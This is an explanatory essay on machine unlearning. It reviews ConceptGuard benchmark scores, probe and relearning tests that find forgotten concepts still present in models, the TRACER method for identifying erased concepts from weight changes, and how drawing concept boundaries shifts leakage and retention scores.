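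The table gives the scores for the original models, the models after training on both halves, and four unlearning methods. SimNPO directly lowers the probability of harmful answers. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the unwanted tokens. In two cases, Kale and Harris also trained models on only the benign half, and the last row gives those scores.

| Model or method | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
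|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Benign half only | 0.56 | – | – | 0.62 |

RMU did best on three of the four models, but on Llama it reached only half the score of the model that saw no harmful examples. Kale and Harris conclude that current methods separate the two uses poorly.

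However, the score measures more than separation. The original Llama scored 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.08 for harmfulness, while the version trained on benign examples scored 0.67 and 0.05. Nearly all of the trained version's advantage comes from better answers to benign questions, which resemble its training examples. The comparison with RMU is more informative because RMU's lower helpfulness and greater harmfulness contribute almost equally to the gap of 0.31.

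Teaching a model to refuse also gives a high score. Kale and Harris trained models on the benign examples and on refusals of the harmful prompts. The smallest Qwen scored 0.34 and Llama scored 0.43, higher than with any of the four unlearning methods. But a model that has learned to refuse may still have the skill, and the researchers say this comparison does not test whether the skill is gone.

This benchmark targets a use of a concept rather than the whole concept. Cybersecurity appears in both the forget set and the retain set, so a method that removed it entirely would fail. The overall score doesn't depend on how the question pairs are assigned to the 68 concepts. Each concept has as many harmful questions as benign ones, so the weighted average over concepts equals the difference between the overall averages for harmful and benign questions.

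A use is also harder to identify from text than a concept. An attacker and a defender can type the same question about a security flaw, and a model given only the question has to treat them alike. ConceptGuard can test the separation of harmful and benign prompts because the two are worded differently. Kale and Harris acknowledge that differences in style between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 could provide a shortcut for telling the prompts apart, and that the benign examples lean towards defence and education.

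We can't tell from the results for individual concepts which ones are naturally easy to divide. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama. If some concepts had a clear internal boundary between good and bad uses, we would expect more agreement between models.

The list of concepts also depends on how broadly the annotators defined each one. They merged rare, narrow concepts into broader ones, so SQL injection, a way of attacking databases, became part of database exploitation. This assumes that examples under the broad label still concern the same thing. If a question about SQL injection is paired with a benign question about database security in general, a model could lose all its knowledge of SQL injection, including how to prevent it, and still answer the benign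 question well.

Kale and Harris also excluded inherently malicious concepts and very narrow activities, because they wanted concepts with real beneficial and harmful uses. They probably excluded the best candidates for bottlenecks, meaning knowledge that harmful projects need and beneficial ones rarely do. ConceptGuard's low scores concern broad fields such as cybersecurity, where the first premise of the recombination argument is strongest, so they aren't evidence against removing bottleneck knowledge.

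## Checking that a concept is gone

A developer who reports that a model has forgotten horses could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What someone has to settle first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not show the concept | which prompts to try, and what counts as showing a horse | outputs on many prompts, including reworded and indirect ones |
| The model does not contain the concept | which activations count as "horse", and which ways of recovering it to rule out | attempts to read the concept from activations or restore it by training |
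| The model behaves as if it had never trained on the concept | which training files to leave out | a comparison with a model retrained without those files |

A model can satisfy one claim and fail the others. For example, a model retrained without the newspaper's earthquake report behaves as if it had never been trained on the report, but it still contains and shows the facts it learned from the encyclopaedia.

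The reverse happens in a system for language models proposed by Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (2026). The original model drafts every answer. The system rejects a draft if an unlearned copy of the model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does, then requests another with the rejected words blocked. On questions about fictitious authors, the system came close to a retrained model at forgetting, even though the original model still wrote the answers.

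The claims about showing and containing a concept both require deciding what the concept includes. The claim about training requires only a list of files, but a concept doesn't come with one, as the Spiderman example showed. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget Stephen King. This could cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations, and each interpretation gives a different list of files.

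### One model, two scores

Suppose the original model answered all 1,000 questions on a test correctly. Of these, 400 concern core cases of the concept, 200 concern borderline cases and 400 are clearly outside it. After removal, the model still correctly answers 20 of the core questions (5 percent), 120 of the borderline ones (60 percent) and 380 of those outside (95 percent).

Leakage is the share of questions inside the concept that the model still answers, and retention is the share outside it.

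| Borderline questions count as | Leakage | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| outside the concept | 20/400 = 5% | (120 + 380)/600 = 83.3% |
| inside the concept | (20 + 120)/600 = 23.3% | 380/400 = 95% |

If the standard is at most 10 percent leakage and at least 80 percent retention, the model passes when borderline questions count as outside the concept and fails when they count as inside. If the limits are 25 and 90 percent, the results are reversed.

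More questions wouldn't solve this, because moving the boundary changes the score far more than sampling error does. With 400 core questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 5 percent leakage is roughly 3 to 8 percent.

Where the boundary is drawn can also change which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose a harsher method gives the same results on core and outside questions, but the model then answers only 10 percent of the borderline ones. Its retention is worse than the milder method's (66.7 percent against 83.3) if borderline questions count as outside the concept, but its leakage is better (6.7 percent against 23.3) if they count as inside.

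### A class that survives in the hidden layers

Tests of outputs can't establish that a model no longer contains a concept. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (AISTATS conference, May 2026), researchers made image classifiers forget whole classes and then looked for those classes in the activations. They froze each network and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its last-layer activations, using labelled pictures of every class, including the forgotten ones.

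The table gives percent accuracy on the forgotten classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small pictures in 200 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class: own answers | CIFAR-10, one class: probe | CIFAR-100, one class: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained without the classes | 0 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
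| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| UNSIR with class-mean weights | 12.9 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 23.0 |

After training on random labels, the CIFAR-10 model never recognised the forgotten class, but a probe still recognised it 92.5 percent of the time. The researchers traced this to the final layer, where unlearning had turned the weights for the forgotten class away from the class's average activation. Pictures of the class still clustered together.

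They then applied the random-label method to the final layer alone. Accuracy on the forgotten class again fell to 0, and accuracy on the other nine was 93.4 percent, slightly higher than when the method changed the whole network. A model whose earlier layers had not changed would therefore have scored better on a test of outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to argue similarly that the last stage of a language model can hide an answer regardless of what the earlier layers still encode.

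The retrained models complicate this result. They were never trained on the forgotten classes, yet a probe recognised the missing CIFAR-10 class 77.4 percent of the time. For CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained model than on the original. The researchers attribute this to features learned from some classes transferring to others. A network that has learned features for legs, fur and hooves from other animals gives a probe most of the information it needs to recognise horses, and the probe learns the rest from its own labelled examples.

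A high probe score is therefore evidence of incomplete removal only if it exceeds the retrained model's score. The random-label method's score was 15 points higher than the retrained model's on CIFAR-10 and 27 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet, so something specific to the forgotten classes probably remained. On CIFAR-100 it was 6 points lower, so we can't judge from the 79 percent score whether the method worked.

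The last row of the table shows the results of the researchers' own remedy. It sets each class's final-layer weights equal to that class's average activation, so a method can't succeed by rotating those weights alone. They combined this with UNSIR, which trains on noise designed to damage the forgotten class and then repairs the others. The probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 31.2 percent, with only a small loss on the other classes. This is progress if the aim is a model that doesn't contain the class. But it is less than half the retrained model's score, so the edited model doesn't resemble one that never trained on the class. It may be impossible for a model to have both properties.

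### Forgetting that training reverses

Another way to look for a hidden concept is to train the model again and see whether the concept returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, did this with several language models. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive requests to make Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They then briefly trained the model on the forgotten material.

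The table compares two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The distance measures how far average activations moved from their original positions along the two main directions of variation in each layer.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten text | Accuracy on retained text | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 |
| Low rate, after unlearning | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
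| Low rate, after relearning | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.4 |
| High rate, after unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 133.2 |
| High rate, after relearning | 2.1 | 1.8 | 104.6 |

Both edited models looked ruined before relearning. One recovered completely and the other hardly at all, and only the distance distinguished them in advance.

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it also destroys abilities the model was meant to keep. A developer would want forgetting to be permanent and selective, but none of their main experiments achieved this. Even a tenth of the forgotten material was enough to restore performance.

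A method that changes only the most influential parameters came closest. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and recovered only to 31.5 percent after further training. However, that training used unrelated text, which is a much weaker test than training on the forgotten text. Accuracy on retained text also fell by 14 points, so the forgetting wasn't very selective.

Relearning has the same problem as probing, because it supplies the information it is meant to detect. Some relearned models reached 83.8 percent on the forgotten text, above the original 78.9, which suggests that they were learning as well as recovering. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model's recovery with that of a retrained reference model. If the edited model recovers faster, it probably kept something from its original training. If both recover at the same speed, the test shows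 only that the material is easy to learn.

### What the changed weights reveal

In October 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that an image generator's weights can reveal which concept a developer erased. Their method, TRACER, needs a list of candidate words and the weights from before and after the edit, but it doesn't generate any pictures.

If D is the difference between the new and old versions of a weight matrix, the edit changes the matrix's output for an input v by Dv. The squared size of that change is vᵀDᵀDv, so the matrix DᵀD records which inputs the edit affects most. TRACER works in four steps:

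1. Rescale the matrices DᵀD and add up those that receive the same kind of input.
2. Calculate the input that each candidate word produces, and reduce the part it has in common with the rest of the vocabulary.
3. Choose the word whose input accounts for the largest share of the change, then the word that accounts for most of what remains, and so on.
4. Stop where the best remaining candidate no longer stands out clearly from the others.

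The researchers tested TRACER on twelve erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one to 20 objects erased at once and 1,000 candidate names. They counted a result as correct only if it listed every erased object and no others. TRACER was right every time except in two combinations of method and number of objects, where it was right 94 percent of the time. It did almost as well with artistic styles.

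Comparing pictures from before and after the edit worked much less well, finding only 16 percent of the erased objects when ESD had erased five, even when the researchers supplied the number to look for. Erasure also changes pictures of related concepts, so these can rank above the concepts that were actually erased. TRACER could often identify a target among closely related concepts, since the candidate names include many breeds of dog and the erased objects include the English springer.

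This check requires the original weights, and its main version finds only names on its list. Deng and colleagues also left out the erasure of faces because the erasure methods they tried damaged too much else.

The trace that TRACER finds comes from the edit, not from any remaining knowledge of the concept. An edit that left a model unable to draw horses could still change the weights in a pattern that points to "horse". The result therefore doesn't show that erasure failed, but it does show that a developer can't assume the target of an edit will stay secret, which matters if the target is a person who asked for privacy.

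TRACER also recovers the name the developer edited, but not the range of things the concept covers. An auditor could use it to check that the target was "horse" and still not know whether the model had also forgotten mules.

### Traces of the target and of its neighbours

A trace that survives removal may belong to the target concept or to something it shares with related concepts. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of named people and other entities by counting how often the target's name appeared in an edited language model's output. They also compared how much probability the edited and original models assigned to words associated with the target at the start of an answer.

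In Llama 3.1 8B, the ReGLU method reduced mentions of the name to 1.5 percent of answers but made the associated words 13 times as probable. Mahmood and colleagues' own method reduced mentions to 1.1 percent and the associated words to about a twentieth of their original probability. Indirect questions, such as descriptions that omit the name, recovered the target 20 percent of the time, down from 64 percent before unlearning. The researchers describe this as operational evidence, not a guarantee of deletion.

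The list of associated words also sets a boundary for the concept. If the target were Albert Einstein, the list might include "relativity" and "physicist". A high probability for those words could mean that the model retained information about Einstein or only about physics, while a low probability could mean that it had lost some information about physics.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) requires a recovered detector to distinguish inputs that contain the erased feature from inputs that don't, because making the output rise again is too easy. A detector for horses should therefore be tested on donkeys rather than trucks. Suppose a probe finds horses 90 percent of the time after erasure but also labels 80 percent of donkeys as horses. It has mostly found a trace of horse-like animals, and removing that trace would probably damage the model's knowledge of donkeys. If the probe mislabels only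 5 percent of donkeys, the trace is much more specific to horses.

As when choosing a dictionary, the researcher must already have decided how to label mules.

### Designing a better test

Fixing the presence criterion and the list of borderline items in advance takes little effort and prevents the worst abuse. In the example with 1,000 questions, an evaluator who had already seen the results could exclude from the concept the 120 borderline questions that the model answered and include the 80 that it didn't. Leakage would then be 20/480, or 4.2 percent, and retention 500/520, or 96.2 percent, both better than under either of the original boundaries. But a developer can also choose a convenient boundary beforehand, so someone else should approve it.

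Evaluators could also publish separate results for core, borderline and outside questions, so that readers can calculate scores for whichever boundary they prefer. This is simpler than reporting scores under several boundaries. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend scoring preservation close to the target separately from general preservation.

A stricter test would require a model to pass under every reasonable boundary, but that may be impossible. Suppose a model answers none of the 400 core questions and all 400 outside ones. To pass, it can answer at most 10 percent of the questions inside the boundary and must answer at least 90 percent of those outside. If the 200 borderline questions count as inside, it can answer at most 60 of them. If they count as outside, it must answer at least 140, so no model can pass under both boundaries. Even a model with perfect scores on the core and outside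 questions could pass under both only if there were no more than 100 borderline questions.

Scoring by distance from the target, as in RippleBench, avoids a sharp cutoff, but evaluators still have to decide how much loss is acceptable at each distance. Similarity is also a poor guide to membership. A wolf looks more like a typical dog than a chihuahua does, so a score based on visual similarity would penalize the loss of wolves less than the loss of chihuahuas.

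Using several judges shows where they disagree. If four out of ten judges place a question inside the concept, an evaluator can count it as 0.4 of a question for leakage and 0.6 for retention. If the judges split this way on all 200 borderline questions, leakage would be 14.2 percent and retention 86.9 percent. These averages are useful for comparing methods, but they may not match where any judge would draw the boundary. If a vaccine researcher and a biosecurity specialist disagree about whether a fact belongs to the concept, each would learn more from a score based on their own classification.

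Language models are cheap to use as judges, but several of them may make the same mistakes. Adding more judges also won't help if the answer depends on who is asking, as it can for the dual-use concepts in ConceptGuard.

I would start by reporting results separately for the three groups of questions and fixing the borderline list in advance, because the other remedies depend on both.

### What a guarantee has to assume

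The usual formal guarantee concerns the claim that a model behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Yoon and colleagues give a version borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy. For every set S of possible outcomes, it requires:

- P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ
- P(retrained model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ make the two models harder to distinguish. The guarantee assumes that the training data, the training procedure and an exact list of what to delete are specified.

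Suppose a developer deletes a list of horse photographs, and a model retrained without them still draws a horse for 20 percent of prompts about racetracks. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the unlearned model must draw a horse for about 18 to 22 percent of those prompts. A model that never drew one would violate the guarantee. To stop the model from drawing horses, the developer would have to delete more files or use a different guarantee.

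A guarantee that a model doesn't contain a concept holds only for a particular set of labels and class of predictors. Linear guardedness, for example, covers only linear predictors of the labels supplied. To guarantee that a model doesn't show the concept, a developer needs a fixed criterion for when an output shows it and a fixed range of prompts. If a model shows the concept on none of 400 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate is probably below 0.75 percent for prompts chosen the same way. That bound doesn't cover the prompts someone would choose when trying to recover the concept.

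A proof can cover several boundaries for a concept at once, just as LEACE can erase several raters' labels, but someone has to specify each boundary before the proof begins.
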